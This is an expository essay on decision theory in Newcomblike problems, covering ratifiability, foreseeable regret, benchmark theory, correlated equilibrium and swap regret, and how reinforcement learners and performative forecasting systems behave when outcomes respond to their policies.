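An agent's decision can give it new evidence. Someone who has just decided to take one box in Newcomb's problem has good reason to think that the closed box is full, and may then wish they had decided to take both. In *An immediate regret principle*, Pruss (2025) considers the principle that a decision is irrational if learning that one has made it would immediately make it rational to regret not having decided differently.

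The principle rules out decisions the agent can foresee regretting, not decisions that merely turn out badly. Someone who makes a sensible bet has no reason to regret it before seeing the result, even if it loses. In Newcomb's problem, a one-boxer can regret the decision before opening anything, because the $1,000 in the clear box is visible. A two-boxer has no such regret, so the principle supports taking both boxes.

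Pruss then describes a case in which the agent regrets every option. The agent can take one of two closed boxes, A or B, and a predictor has put $1,000 in the box it expected the agent to leave. If the predictor is right 60 percent of the time, an agent that decides on A should expect $400 from A and $600 from B, so it wishes it had decided on B. Deciding on B leads to the same regret about A. The case is realistic, since people can often guess a friend's choices with better than 50 percent accuracy.

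Either every option here is irrational or the principle is false. Pruss leans toward the second view and suggests a weaker principle: learning that one has *rationally* made a decision never makes regret rationally required. If neither choice of box is rationally made, the case is not a counterexample to it. The weaker principle still implies that one-boxing in Newcomb's problem is not rational, but unlike the original, it provides no argument that two-boxing is rational.

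### Ratifiable policies

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had already turned a similar idea into a condition on choice, called ratifiability. A policy is ratifiable if all the actions it selects are still best on the supposition that one has that policy. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, define it for environments that respond to the agent's probabilities of acting. Let $q_\pi(a)$ be the expected utility of action $a$ when the environment is responding to policy $\pi$. In a problem with a single decision, $\pi$ is ratifiable if

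$$\pi(a)>0 \ \Rightarrow\ q_\pi(a)=\max_b q_\pi(b).$$

An agent with a ratifiable policy cannot gain by switching to another action while the environment keeps responding to the old policy. If it used the policy for many rounds, its external regret per round would therefore go to zero. In this notation, policy-level expected utility is $\sum_a \pi(a)q_\pi(a)$.

Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds continuously, so that small changes in the agent's probabilities have small effects. They also define a weaker form of ratifiability, which requires only that all the actions the agent might take under the policy are equally good. Every policy that always takes the same action, such as one-boxing, meets this requirement.

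### Two versions of Death in Damascus

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* retells an old story in which a man meets Death in a market in Damascus and flees to Aleppo. Death is waiting for him there, and explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. Gibbard and Harper turned the story into a decision problem in which Death has predicted where the man will go and the man must choose a city.

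Bell and colleagues assume that Death knows the man's probabilities but not which city he will pick, and goes to each city with the same probability as the man does. Surviving is worth 10 and dying is worth 0. A man who is certain to go to Aleppo dies there, and wishes he had decided on Damascus. If he is equally likely to go to either city, each gives him an expected utility of 5. Choosing between the cities with equal probability is the only ratifiable policy and also the best one.

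In an asymmetric version, dying in Aleppo is still worth 5. Let $p$ be the probability that the man goes to Aleppo. Aleppo then has an expected utility of $5p+10(1-p)=10-5p$, and Damascus has $10p$. The policy's expected utility is

$$p(10-5p)+(1-p)\,10p=20p-15p^2.$$

| Probability of going to Aleppo | Expected utility of Aleppo | Expected utility of Damascus | Expected utility of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
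| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 8.33 | 3.33 | 5 |
| 2/3 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The two cities are equally good only when $p$ is 2/3, so this is the only ratifiable policy. It is also the best policy, with a value of 20/3.

Newcomb's problem gives the opposite result. Bell and colleagues use a small version in which the clear box is worth 5 and the closed box contains 10 with probability $p$, where $p$ is now the probability that the agent one-boxes. One-boxing is worth $10p$ and two-boxing is worth $5+10p$, so the only ratifiable policy is to two-box every time. A policy that one-boxes with probability $p$ has value $5+5p$, so always two-boxing, with a value of 5, is the worst policy available.

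The two criteria differ because raising $p$ has two effects. The agent takes the first action more often, and the environment also responds to the new probability. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the expected utilities of the two actions and $U$ is that of the policy, then

$$\frac{dU}{dp}=(q_1-q_2)+\left[p\,\frac{dq_1}{dp}+(1-p)\frac{dq_2}{dp}\right].$$

Ratifiability depends only on $q_1-q_2$, the gain from changing the action with the environment held fixed. In Newcomb's problem this gain is always −5, while the response in the square brackets adds 10. In the asymmetric Death in Damascus, the gain and the response both happen to equal $10-15p$, so they are zero at the same $p$.

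They are equal only because surviving is worth the same in both cities. If surviving in Damascus were worth 8 instead of 10, the ratifiable policy would be to go to Aleppo with probability 10/13, and the best policy would be to go there with probability 9/13. The difference in value is small (about 6.15 against 6.23), but an agent still has to accept some foreseeable regret to do as well as possible.

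A problem can also have several ratifiable policies. Bell and colleagues give the example of a game against an opponent that uses the same policy as the agent. Both players get 2 if both pick *a*, 1 if both pick *b*, and nothing otherwise. Always picking *a* and always picking *b* are both ratifiable. Picking *a* with probability 1/3 is also ratifiable because it makes the two actions equally good, but its expected payoff is only 2/3, lower than that of any other policy.

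If the environment's response can change abruptly, there may be no ratifiable policy. Suppose Death goes to Aleppo if the man is at least 50 percent likely to go there, and otherwise goes to Damascus. If surviving is worth 10 and dying is worth 0, flipping a fair coin still gives the man his highest possible expected utility, 5. But once he decides to flip it, he knows that Death will be in Aleppo, so he would rather go to Damascus for certain.

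### No regrets

In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) names a broader principle after the singer Edith Piaf. Under Piaf's maxim, a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting a decision. Arntzenius argues that evidential and causal expected utility both violate it.

Under evidential expected utility, foreseeable regret can come from new information. Suppose the Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90 percent of their games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. The Yankees are the better bet, with an expected gain of 70 cents, while a bet on the Red Sox has an expected loss of 70 cents. Before each game, a perfect predictor tells the bettor whether she will win her bet. If she is told she will win, betting on the Red Sox brings her $2 instead of $1, and if she is told she will lose, it costs her $1 instead of $2. Evidential expected utility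 therefore favors the Red Sox after either announcement, so the bettor knows beforehand that she will stop preferring the Yankees bet.

Similarly, a one-boxer in Newcomb's problem knows that if she saw inside the closed box, she would want both boxes, whatever it contained. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that an agent maximizing evidential expected utility would pay £100,000 not to be shown the contents before choosing. If the predictor is right 95 percent of the time, the agent expects £950,000, minus the fee, if it doesn't look, but only £51,000 if it does, because it will then take both boxes.

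Arntzenius objects that an agent should trust its better-informed future self, just as it would take advice from a friend who shared its goals and knew more. Causal expected utility satisfies this requirement in Newcomb's problem. It uses the agent's unconditional probabilities for the contents of the box, and an agent cannot expect new evidence to move those probabilities in a particular direction. Two-boxing is therefore better both before and after the agent looks in the box.

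The agent's own decision causes the trouble for causal expected utility. In 2007, Andy Egan published several counterexamples to causal decision theory, including one about a button that kills all psychopaths. In Arntzenius's version, Johnny would like to press the button, but not if he is a psychopath.

| Act | Johnny is a psychopath | Johnny is not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −100 | 10 |
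| Don't press | 0 | 0 |

Johnny thinks there is only a 1 percent chance that he is a psychopath. Pressing the button therefore has a causal expected utility of 0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9, against zero for not pressing. But he also thinks that 90 percent of people who would press it are psychopaths, and that nobody who would not press it is one. Once he has decided to press, the causal expected utility of pressing falls to 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89, and he regrets the decision. If he decides not to press, he becomes certain that he is not a psychopath and regrets not pressing.

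Egan thought it clearly irrational to press. Wedgwood agrees, and takes the case as evidence against ratifiability too. Neither option is ratifiable, so a theory that requires ratifiable choices implies that Johnny has no rational option, although leaving the button alone seems perfectly sensible. Evidential expected utility favors leaving it alone, but Egan aimed his cases at people who had already rejected that standard because it favors one-boxing.

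Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, replies that Egan's examples add nothing to the existing case against causal decision theory. If Newcomb's problem does not refute the theory, the button doesn't either. In both problems, an act is bad news about something it does not cause. However, a two-boxer remains content with the decision after hearing the bad news, whereas Johnny does not. Whether this difference matters depends on whether foreseeable regret is a reason against acting.

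### Deliberation that ends in a mixed choice

Arntzenius thinks that it is, and proposes a way for Johnny to avoid it. When pressing looks better, Johnny should become slightly more confident that he will press, revise his opinion about whether he is a psychopath, and calculate again, rather than immediately becoming certain that he will press. Much of this proposal comes from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who modeled deliberation as gradual adjustment.

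If Johnny's probability of pressing is $x$, his probability of being a psychopath is $0.9x$, and pressing has a causal expected utility of

$$-100(0.9x)+10(1-0.9x)=10-99x.$$

This is zero when $x$ is 10/99, or about 10 percent. (Arntzenius gives 1/11, but pressing would still be worth 1 at that value.) Pressing and not pressing are then equally good, so Johnny has no reason to adjust further. Such a resting point always exists if there are finitely many acts and states and the adjustments are continuous.

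Arntzenius interprets the 10 percent as Johnny's confidence, at the end of rational deliberation, that he will press, not as a plan to use a randomizing device. The theory therefore specifies what Johnny should believe about his own action but not which action he should take, which Arntzenius admits is odd. When there are several resting points, an ideally rational agent is at one with the highest utility.

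This kind of deliberation can still settle on a choice that does not maximize policy-level expected utility. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a choice among a red, a green and a transparent box. The transparent box always contains £100, and a predictor has filled the others according to its forecast.

| Box taken | Forecast red | Forecast green | Forecast transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
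| Red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| Green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
| Transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

An agent that considers the three forecasts equally likely first leans toward red. As it becomes more confident that it will choose red, it increasingly expects that the predictor forecast red, which makes green more attractive. Red and green are equally attractive when the agent is 2/3 confident of choosing red and 1/3 confident of choosing green. If the predictor's forecasts are random in the same proportions, either box is worth £110 on average. Always taking the red box would be worth £120, but the agent would always wish it had taken the green one.

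### Predictors that foresee the act

Whether a mixed choice succeeds depends on how much the predictor knows. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, distinguishes predictors that know only the agent's probabilities from predictors that also foresee the resulting act. Bell and colleagues' treatment of Death in Damascus works because their Death does not know which city the man's randomizing will select. Plommer objects that this spoils the story, since the man could flip a coin and have an even chance of escaping.

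Plommer's main example is a game show in which the host has put $100 in whichever of two boxes he foresaw that the contestant would not open. Opening box A also earns a bonus of $10. Arntzenius's method leads to a probability of 11/20 for opening box A. The contestant then thinks that the money is in A with probability 9/20 and in B with probability 11/20, so opening either box seems worth $55. But a contestant who acts on these probabilities will never find the $100, because the host has also foreseen the outcome of the randomizing. The mixed choice is worth only the bonus times the probability of opening A, or $5.50.

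The mistake is to average the values of opening A and opening B as if the draw were independent of where the money is. Plommer compares this to betting on the species of an unseen pet. Bets on "cat" and "dog" may each be fair, but a rule that requires betting on "cat" exactly when the animal's brother is a dog always loses.

The same problem arises for every mixed choice of this kind. Write $C(x\mid y)$ for the causal expected utility of $x$ on the supposition that the agent does $y$, and let $M$ be a choice that leads to act 1 with probability $p$ and act 2 otherwise. If each act is equally strong evidence about the state whether or not it results from a mixed choice, then

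$$C(M\mid M)=p\,C(1\mid 1)+(1-p)\,C(2\mid 2),$$
$$C(1\mid M)=p\,C(1\mid 1)+(1-p)\,C(1\mid 2).$$

If act 2 is not ratifiable because act 1 looks better once the agent has chosen act 2, then $C(1\mid 2)$ is greater than $C(2\mid 2)$. An agent that has settled on the mixture $M$ would therefore rather do act 1 for certain and, by the same reasoning, would also rather do act 2 for certain. So if neither act is ratifiable, no mixture of them is either. In Johnny's case, acting on a 10 percent probability of pressing has an expected utility of 10/99 × (−89), or about −9, while both definite acts seem to him to be worth zero.

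This is consistent with the proof by Bell and colleagues that a ratifiable policy exists, because they calculate the value of an action differently. They treat a predictor that forecasts the act itself as part of an ordinary environment, whose rewards depend only on the action. If Death always follows the man, then Aleppo is worth 5 and Damascus is worth 0 in the asymmetric version. Always going to Aleppo is then ratifiable by their definition and has the highest policy-level expected utility. Plommer instead calculates the value of Damascus with Death still waiting in Aleppo. Damascus is then worth 10, so the man regrets going to Aleppo.

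### Choosing despite regret

Plommer reports that the philosopher James Joyce accepts Arntzenius's account of what Johnny should believe but rejects Piaf's maxim. Joyce thinks Johnny should revise his beliefs before acting because they are inconsistent, not because of regret. Given what Johnny thinks about people who would press, a 1 percent chance that he is a psychopath implies only a 1 in 90 chance that he will press. Yet he calculates that he should press, and he believes that he follows such calculations.

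Once Johnny's beliefs have settled, pressing and not pressing have the same causal expected utility, and Joyce considers either rational. Johnny may regret whichever he chooses, but he will have chosen using all the information available to him. Plommer tentatively agrees, except that Plommer's calculation rules out the mixed choices Joyce also permits. Plommer adds that ratifiability cannot be a requirement, because none of the options is ratifiable and a person can't be obliged to do something impossible.

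This defense keeps causal decision theory consistent but gives up the verdict that made Egan's case persuasive, because it allows Johnny to press the button even though he will then think it 90 percent likely that he has killed himself. The defense also doesn't explain how he could carry out either decision, since the other option starts to look better as he becomes sure of what he will do.

### Benchmark theory

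Wedgwood's rule of comparing each option with the average, known as benchmark theory, aims to recommend leaving Johnny's button alone as well as two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. It makes the comparison within each state and weights it by the probability of the state conditional on the act. With $n$ options, as *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* sets out the formula, the value of act $a$ is

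$$\sum_s P(s\mid a)\left[u(a,s)-\frac1n\sum_b u(b,s)\right].$$

Wedgwood uses a scene from *The Lord of the Rings* to motivate the comparisons within states. Frodo wishes that the danger had not come in his lifetime, and Gandalf replies that people can decide only what to do with the time they are given. Wedgwood concludes that an agent should ignore how good one state is compared with another, because the agent cannot choose between states.

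The argument for conditional probabilities is an analogy with belief. "It is raining and I don't believe that it is raining" may well be true, but nobody can correctly believe it, because believing it would make it false. The relevant probability is therefore a claim's probability on the supposition that one believes it. Wedgwood holds that choices work the same way, so an agent should assess an act on the supposition that it chooses that act.

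In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing pays $500 more than the average and one-boxing $500 less, whatever the closed box contains. For Johnny, the average utility is −50 if he is a psychopath and 5 if he is not. The value of pressing is then 0.9 × (−50) + 0.1 × 5 = −44.5, and the value of not pressing is −5. The theory therefore gives the verdicts Wedgwood wanted in both cases.

The benchmark also makes the theory fragile, and Wedgwood's separate rule for discarding dominated options does not solve every resulting problem. Suppose Johnny gets a second, more brutal button, worth 20 if he is not a psychopath and −300 if he is. Pressing it would be just as strong evidence that he is a psychopath as pressing the first. No option dominates any other, so the rule discards nothing.

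| Option | Psychopath | Not a psychopath | Benchmark value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original button | −100 | 10 | 30 |
| Brutal button | −300 | 20 | −149 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | −10 |

The brutal button lowers the average for psychopaths to about −133, so the original button now compares well with that average. Benchmark theory therefore recommends pressing the original button, even though Johnny's expected utility given that he does so is still −89. Minimax regret had a similar defect in the omelet problem. Minimizing expected regret avoided the defect there because the probabilities of the states did not depend on the act, as they do here.

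### From deliberation to equilibrium

When the environment consists of other deliberating agents, ratifiability becomes the game-theoretic idea of a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing its own while the others keep theirs. Bell and colleagues note that if an agent plays a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, that policy is ratifiable exactly when the two copies form a Nash equilibrium.

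Arntzenius describes a more general result by Skyrms. Suppose all players start with the same beliefs about what everyone will do, treat the players' actions as independent, and know how the others adjust their beliefs. Then the resting points of their deliberation are exactly the Nash equilibria. These assumptions are strong, and independence in particular is often false. Drivers at a junction can see the same traffic light, so one driver's choice is evidence about what the other will do.

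Correlated equilibrium, which the economist Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, allows for this. Suppose two drivers can each wait or go, with the following payoffs for the driver whose choice is in the row.

| | Other driver waits | Other driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 6 | 2 |
| Go | 7 | 0 |

A signal tells each driver privately what to do. A third of the time it tells both to wait. Otherwise it tells one driver, picked at random, to go and the other to wait. A driver told to go knows that the other is waiting, so going yields 7 and waiting would yield 6. For a driver told to wait, the other is equally likely to wait or go, so waiting yields 4 on average and going would yield 3.5. Both therefore do as they are told and average 5. If they randomized independently, in the symmetric Nash equilibrium each would wait with probability 2/3 and average about 4.67.

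In general, let $D(a,o)$ be the probability that the player takes action $a$ while the others take actions $o$. The distribution $D$ is a correlated equilibrium if, for each player and every pair of actions $a$ and $b$,

$$\sum_o D(a,o)\,[u(b,o)-u(a,o)]\le 0.$$

Dividing by the probability of $a$ turns this into ratifiability. The player takes its own action as evidence about what the others are doing, then holds their actions fixed and asks whether another action would be better. Skyrms and the economist Hyun Song Shin explored this connection to Jeffrey's idea. Aumann argued in 1987 that correlated equilibrium expresses rationality, because players who share a prior and always maximize expected utility given their information will play one.

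### Swap regret

Players can also reach correlated equilibrium by learning from past rounds, without a signal or a shared prior. For this they need low swap regret, which is the shortfall against replacing each action, wherever the agent played it, by another. If $o_t$ is what the other players did in round $t$, it is

$$\max_{\phi}\sum_{t=1}^T\big[u(\phi(a_t),o_t)-u(a_t,o_t)\big],$$

where $\phi$ assigns a replacement to each action. External regret allows only replacements that turn every action into the same one.

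With two actions, an agent that has no external regret also has no swap regret, but with three or more it can still have swap regret. Suppose a commuter cycles on dry days and takes the bus on wet ones, and half the days are dry.

| | Dry | Wet |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 2 | 0 |
| Bus | 0 | 2 |
| Scooter | 3 | 0 |

The commuter averages 2 per day, and no fixed choice would have averaged more than 1.5, so the commuter has no positive external regret. But if the commuter had ridden the scooter on every day spent cycling, the average would have been 2.5, so swap regret is 0.5 per day.

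To see why low swap regret leads to correlated equilibrium, let $D$ be the shares of past rounds in which each combination of actions occurred. Swap regret per round is then

$$\sum_a\max_b\sum_o D(a,o)\,[u(b,o)-u(a,o)].$$

No term of the outer sum can be negative, because an action can always replace itself. If swap regret per round goes to zero for every player, each term must also go to zero, so the inequalities that define correlated equilibrium hold in the limit. The players' record approaches the set of correlated equilibria, although it may keep moving within that set.

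Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1997 that players reach the set of correlated equilibria if they respond optimally to calibrated forecasts of one another's actions. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, events given a 30 percent chance happen about 30 percent of the time. An action that was the best response to such forecasts was also the best response, on average, to what happened in the rounds where the player took it, so the player would have gained nothing by replacing it with another action in those rounds. In 2000, Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published a simpler procedure that needs no forecasts. A player usually repeats its last action, but switches to another with a probability proportional to how much it would have gained by playing that other action every time it had played the last one.

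All these procedures judge a replacement against the other players' recorded moves, so in the prisoner's dilemma they too lead to mutual defection. The drivers' game has better equilibria, but they still fall short of the result of a policy-level calculation. If both drivers are certain to have the same policy and randomize independently, always waiting gives each of them 6, more than any other policy. Always waiting is not ratifiable, because a driver who knows that the other is waiting would get 7 by going.

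## What learning systems settle on when outcomes depend on their policy

A carmaker might compare driving styles by having a self-driving car choose at random each morning between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers can't tell which style the car is using that day, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving may well perform better. If the maker then sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully, people will learn that these cars give way and will cut in front of them. The trial compared two actions under a single policy, the random one, so it did not measure how drivers would respond to a different policy.

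Bell and colleagues use a similar example to introduce Newcomblike decision processes. These extend the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error. In a Markov decision process, the probabilities of the next state and the reward depend on the current state and the agent's action. In a Newcomblike decision process, they also depend on the agent's policy, including how likely it was to choose other actions and what it would have done in other states.

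### Learning a value for each action

Many reinforcement learners keep an estimate $Q(a)$ of how much reward each action brings. In a problem with a single state, a learner that takes action $a$ and receives reward $r$ updates its estimate by

$$Q(a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(a)+\alpha r,$$

where the step size $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. An epsilon-greedy learner usually takes the action with the highest estimate and explores other actions with a small probability $\epsilon$. A softmax learner takes each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q(a)/\tau}$. When the temperature $\tau$ is low, it almost always takes the action with the highest estimate.

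The environment responds to the learner's current policy, so the learner's reward estimates compare actions under that policy. In the small Newcomb's problem from the previous section, the clear box holds 5 and the closed box holds 10 with probability $p$, where $p$ is the learner's probability of one-boxing. At $p=0.5$, one-boxing averages 5 and two-boxing averages 10, so the learner two-boxes more often. At $p=0.1$, the averages have fallen to 1 and 6, but two-boxing still earns 5 more. A learner that keeps adjusting ends up always two-boxing. Its average reward, $5+5p$, falls from 7.5 at $p=0.5$ to 5, whereas always one-boxing would have earned 10.

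Bell and colleagues prove in general that a learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy if its probability of taking an action with the highest estimate approaches 1 and its estimates become accurate whenever its policy converges. A policy is ratifiable if all the actions it takes are still best while the environment responds to that policy. If the learner settled on any other policy, it would eventually estimate that another action was better and switch to it. Common update rules, such as Q-learning and SARSA, satisfy the accuracy condition if the environment responds continuously, the learner never stops exploring, and its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

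A learner that stops exploring can converge to any policy whose chosen actions are equally good, which includes always one-boxing. Even this weaker condition can exclude every good policy. In one of Bell and colleagues' examples, action 2 gives a reward of $-100(p-1/2)^2$, where $p$ is the probability of action 1, and action 1 gives 1 more. The best policy takes action 1 with probability 0.505 and averages about 0.5. Because the two actions are never equally good, a learner that converges must settle on one of them, for a reward of −24 with action 1 or −25 with action 2.

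All this depends on what the predictor responds to. If it forecasts the act itself, the environment is ordinary, and a standard learner would learn to one-box because one-boxing brings more reward each time. In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), basic learners in a robot version of Newcomb's problem learned the action with the highest expected utility.

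### Learners that never settle

The theorem restricts where a learner can converge, but not every learner converges. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is choosing each city with equal probability. An epsilon-greedy learner whose exploration fades always strongly favors one city, so it cannot converge. Death goes to that city too, so the man dies almost every time.

Failing to converge can also help. Suppose an epsilon-greedy learner in the small Newcomb's problem scores each action by its average past reward and has one-boxed nearly every time so far, with one-boxing averaging 10. When the learner explores two-boxing, it gets 15, so it switches. The predictor then leaves the closed box empty, and two-boxing yields only 5. The average for two-boxing soon drops below 10, and the learner returns to one-boxing. As exploration becomes rarer, these episodes take up a vanishing share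 of the rounds, and the average reward approaches 10. The learner has an external regret of about 5 per round and never settles on a policy, so the theorem does not apply. If it had started out two-boxing, it would have found that one-boxing yielded nothing and kept two-boxing.

Bell and colleagues also derive conditions on how often such learners can take each action in the long run. If an epsilon-greedy learner takes several actions with positive long-run frequency, each of those actions must be worth the same when the learner always takes it. In the asymmetric Death in Damascus, always going to Aleppo is worth 5 and always going to Damascus is worth 0. An epsilon-greedy learner therefore cannot keep going to both cities at stable frequencies. If it settles on one city, it gets at most 5 in the long run, compared with 6.67 for the best policy.

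A softmax learner can do better because it can mix its actions. Bell and colleagues tested one in the same problem, where the best policy, a 2/3 chance of Aleppo, is ratifiable. They set the temperature in round $n$ to $n^{-k}$ and counted a run as successful if the estimated value of Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 rounds. They ran the learner 20,000 times for most values of $k$ and 510,000 times for each tested value from 0.5 to 0.55. The learner converged reliably when the temperature fell slowly enough. The success rate consistently had a kink at $k=0.5$. One plausible reason is that the error in an average of $n$ rewards shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$. If the temperature shrinks faster than that, small errors in the estimates can push the learner into always choosing the same city.

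Slow cooling does not always make a softmax learner converge. Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions in which equal mixing is the only ratifiable policy, but a softmax learner that comes close to equal mixing tends to move away again. They prove that the learner almost surely never converges.

They suspect that the same happens in a version of rock-paper-scissors where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent plays each move with the same probability as the learner. In five runs, a softmax learner with temperature $1/\log t$ in round $t$ showed no sign of converging. In another five, an epsilon-greedy learner that explored 1 percent of the time favored one move for a while, then another, and each cycle was longer than the last.

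The only ratifiable policy in this game is to play all three moves equally often. It averages $(1+0-10)/3=-3$, the lowest of any policy. Always making the same move draws every round and earns 0, but this policy is not ratifiable because a different move would have won. The epsilon-greedy learner cycles through the moves, favoring one at a time. While it favors one move, its policy is worth about −0.09 per round, far more than the −3 it would get by converging to the ratifiable policy.

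### Learning a value for each policy

A learner can avoid the problem by estimating the value of whole policies. In the small Newcomb's problem, it could try eleven policies, with $p = 0, 0.1, \ldots, 1$, and follow each one long enough to measure its average reward. The averages would rise from 5 to 10, and the learner would settle on one-boxing. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work showing that learners of this kind converge to the option with the highest evidential expected utility among those they consider. But as with the block method for policy regret, each trial must be long, and a problem with many states has far too many policies to try one at a time. A learner could instead train a model to predict a policy's value from its description, but Bell and colleagues consider the practicality of this an open question.

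Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested an agent that scores every policy on a grid. Infra-Bayesian agents guard against the worst case over a set of hypotheses, but here the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so there was only one hypothesis. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the clear box held 1 and the closed box held 10 or nothing. With a predictor of accuracy $c$, always one-boxing is worth $10c$ and always two-boxing is worth $1+10(1-c)$, so one-boxing is better when $c$ is above 0.55. The agent switched from two-boxing to one-boxing at that accuracy and earned the highest possible average reward. It also found the best policies in the asymmetric Death in Damascus. Because the agent was told how the environment responds, these experiments show that it can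 plan over policies but don't test the harder task of learning the response.

The source of the reward also matters. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, considers an agent that tries to get the highest score from an overseer. Suppose the agent faces Newcomb's problem with the usual sums and a predictor that is right 90 percent of the time. If the overseer counts the money and scores the agent accordingly, the agent's own decision theory determines what it does. If the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took, it has to estimate the money. An overseer using conditional probabilities would give a score of 900,000 for one-boxing and 101,000 for two-boxing. Even an agent that maximizes causal expected utility would then one-box, because its act causes the score. An overseer using causal probabilities would score two-boxing higher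 by 1,000, and the agent would two-box whichever theory it followed.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Forecasting systems can also face an environment that responds to them. If a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, the rate itself makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. They write $\mathcal D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ for the model's loss on a data point $z$. The loss of model $\theta'$ on the data that $\theta$ induces is then

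$$L(\theta,\theta')=\mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta').$$

Let $L(\theta,\theta')$ be the loss of model $\theta'$ on the data that deploying $\theta$ induces. A model $\theta$ is performatively stable if $\theta'=\theta$ minimizes $L(\theta,\theta')$, so no other model would do better on the data $\theta$ induces. It is performatively optimal if it minimizes $L(\theta,\theta)$, the loss of a model on the data it induces itself. A stable model has no external regret and resembles a ratifiable policy, while an optimal model maximizes policy-level expected utility.

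Suppose a forecaster announces a probability $\theta$ that a product will sell out, and the announcement attracts buyers, so that the true probability is $q=0.3+0.5\theta$. The forecaster's loss is the squared difference between $\theta$ and the outcome, which is 1 if the product sells out and 0 if not. As Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, use in their analysis, the expected squared loss has two parts:

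$$(q-\theta)^2+q(1-q).$$

The first part measures the forecast's error and the second how unpredictable the outcome is. Substituting for $q$ gives a total of $0.3-0.1\theta$.

| Forecast | True probability | Loss from error | Loss from unpredictability | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

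The stable forecast is 0.6. A sellout then happens 60 percent of the time, and the loss is 0.24. The optimal forecast is 1, which leads to a sellout 80 percent of the time and has a loss of 0.20. It has a regret of 0.04 on the data it induces, because a forecast of 0.8 would have lost only 0.16 on the same outcomes. The optimal forecast has a lower loss than the stable one because it makes the outcome more predictable. But it also overstates the chance of a sellout, so a shopkeeper who trusts it will wrongly treat a sellout as certain.

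Companies often deal with shifting data by retraining their models on the latest observations. In this example, retraining means announcing the frequency that followed the previous forecast. Forecasts that start at 0 move to 0.3, 0.45, 0.525 and so on, halving the distance to 0.6 each time. A forecaster that starts at the optimal forecast of 1 moves away from it, to 0.8, then 0.7, then 0.65.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond weakly enough to the model. When the response is weak, stable and optimal models are also close together. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that when the response is stronger, a stable model can be the worst one available, even if it is the only stable model and retraining converges to it.

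For example, suppose a bus company runs a fraction $\theta$ of its full timetable at a cost of $\theta^2/2$, and earns $z$ per unit of service. Passengers come to rely on frequent buses, so in the long run $z=0.75\theta$. The long-run profit is then $0.75\theta^2-0.5\theta^2=0.25\theta^2$, so the full timetable is best. But a company that takes last year's $z$ as given maximizes $z\theta-\theta^2/2$ by setting $\theta=z$, so every year it cuts service to three quarters of what it was. It converges to running no buses and making no profit, the worst long-run outcome.

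### Low external regret makes forecasts stable

A single stable model may not exist. Suppose health officials prevent an outbreak whenever its forecast probability is above one half, and the outbreak occurs otherwise. A forecast of 0 is followed by an outbreak, so retraining on the latest data produces a forecast of 1. Officials then prevent the next outbreak, retraining produces a forecast of 0 again, and the forecasts alternate forever. When a stable model exists, finding it can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game.

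Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid both difficulties by letting the forecaster randomize. A mixture of models is stable if no single model would do better, on average, on the data that the mixture induces. They prove that if a learner has sublinear external regret, picking one of its first $T$ models at random gives a mixture whose expected regret against the data it induces is at most

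$$\text{Regret}_T/T.$$

The result holds however people respond, even if they respond strongly or abruptly. The proof has two steps. First, standard regret guarantees hold even if each data point depends on the model in use, so no fixed model would have done much better on the recorded data. Second, the difference between those data and their expected values averages out, because each point is a fresh draw from the distribution the current model induces.

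In the outbreak example, a forecaster could announce the frequency of outbreaks over all past rounds, not just the latest one. If its first forecast is 0, the next are 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, approaching 1/2. The average loss approaches 1/4, the lowest any forecast can achieve here. Farina and Perdomo extend the theorem to several learners that affect one another's data and to populations that remember earlier models. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), they give a direct proof that stable mixtures exist and a method that finds one after trying few models.

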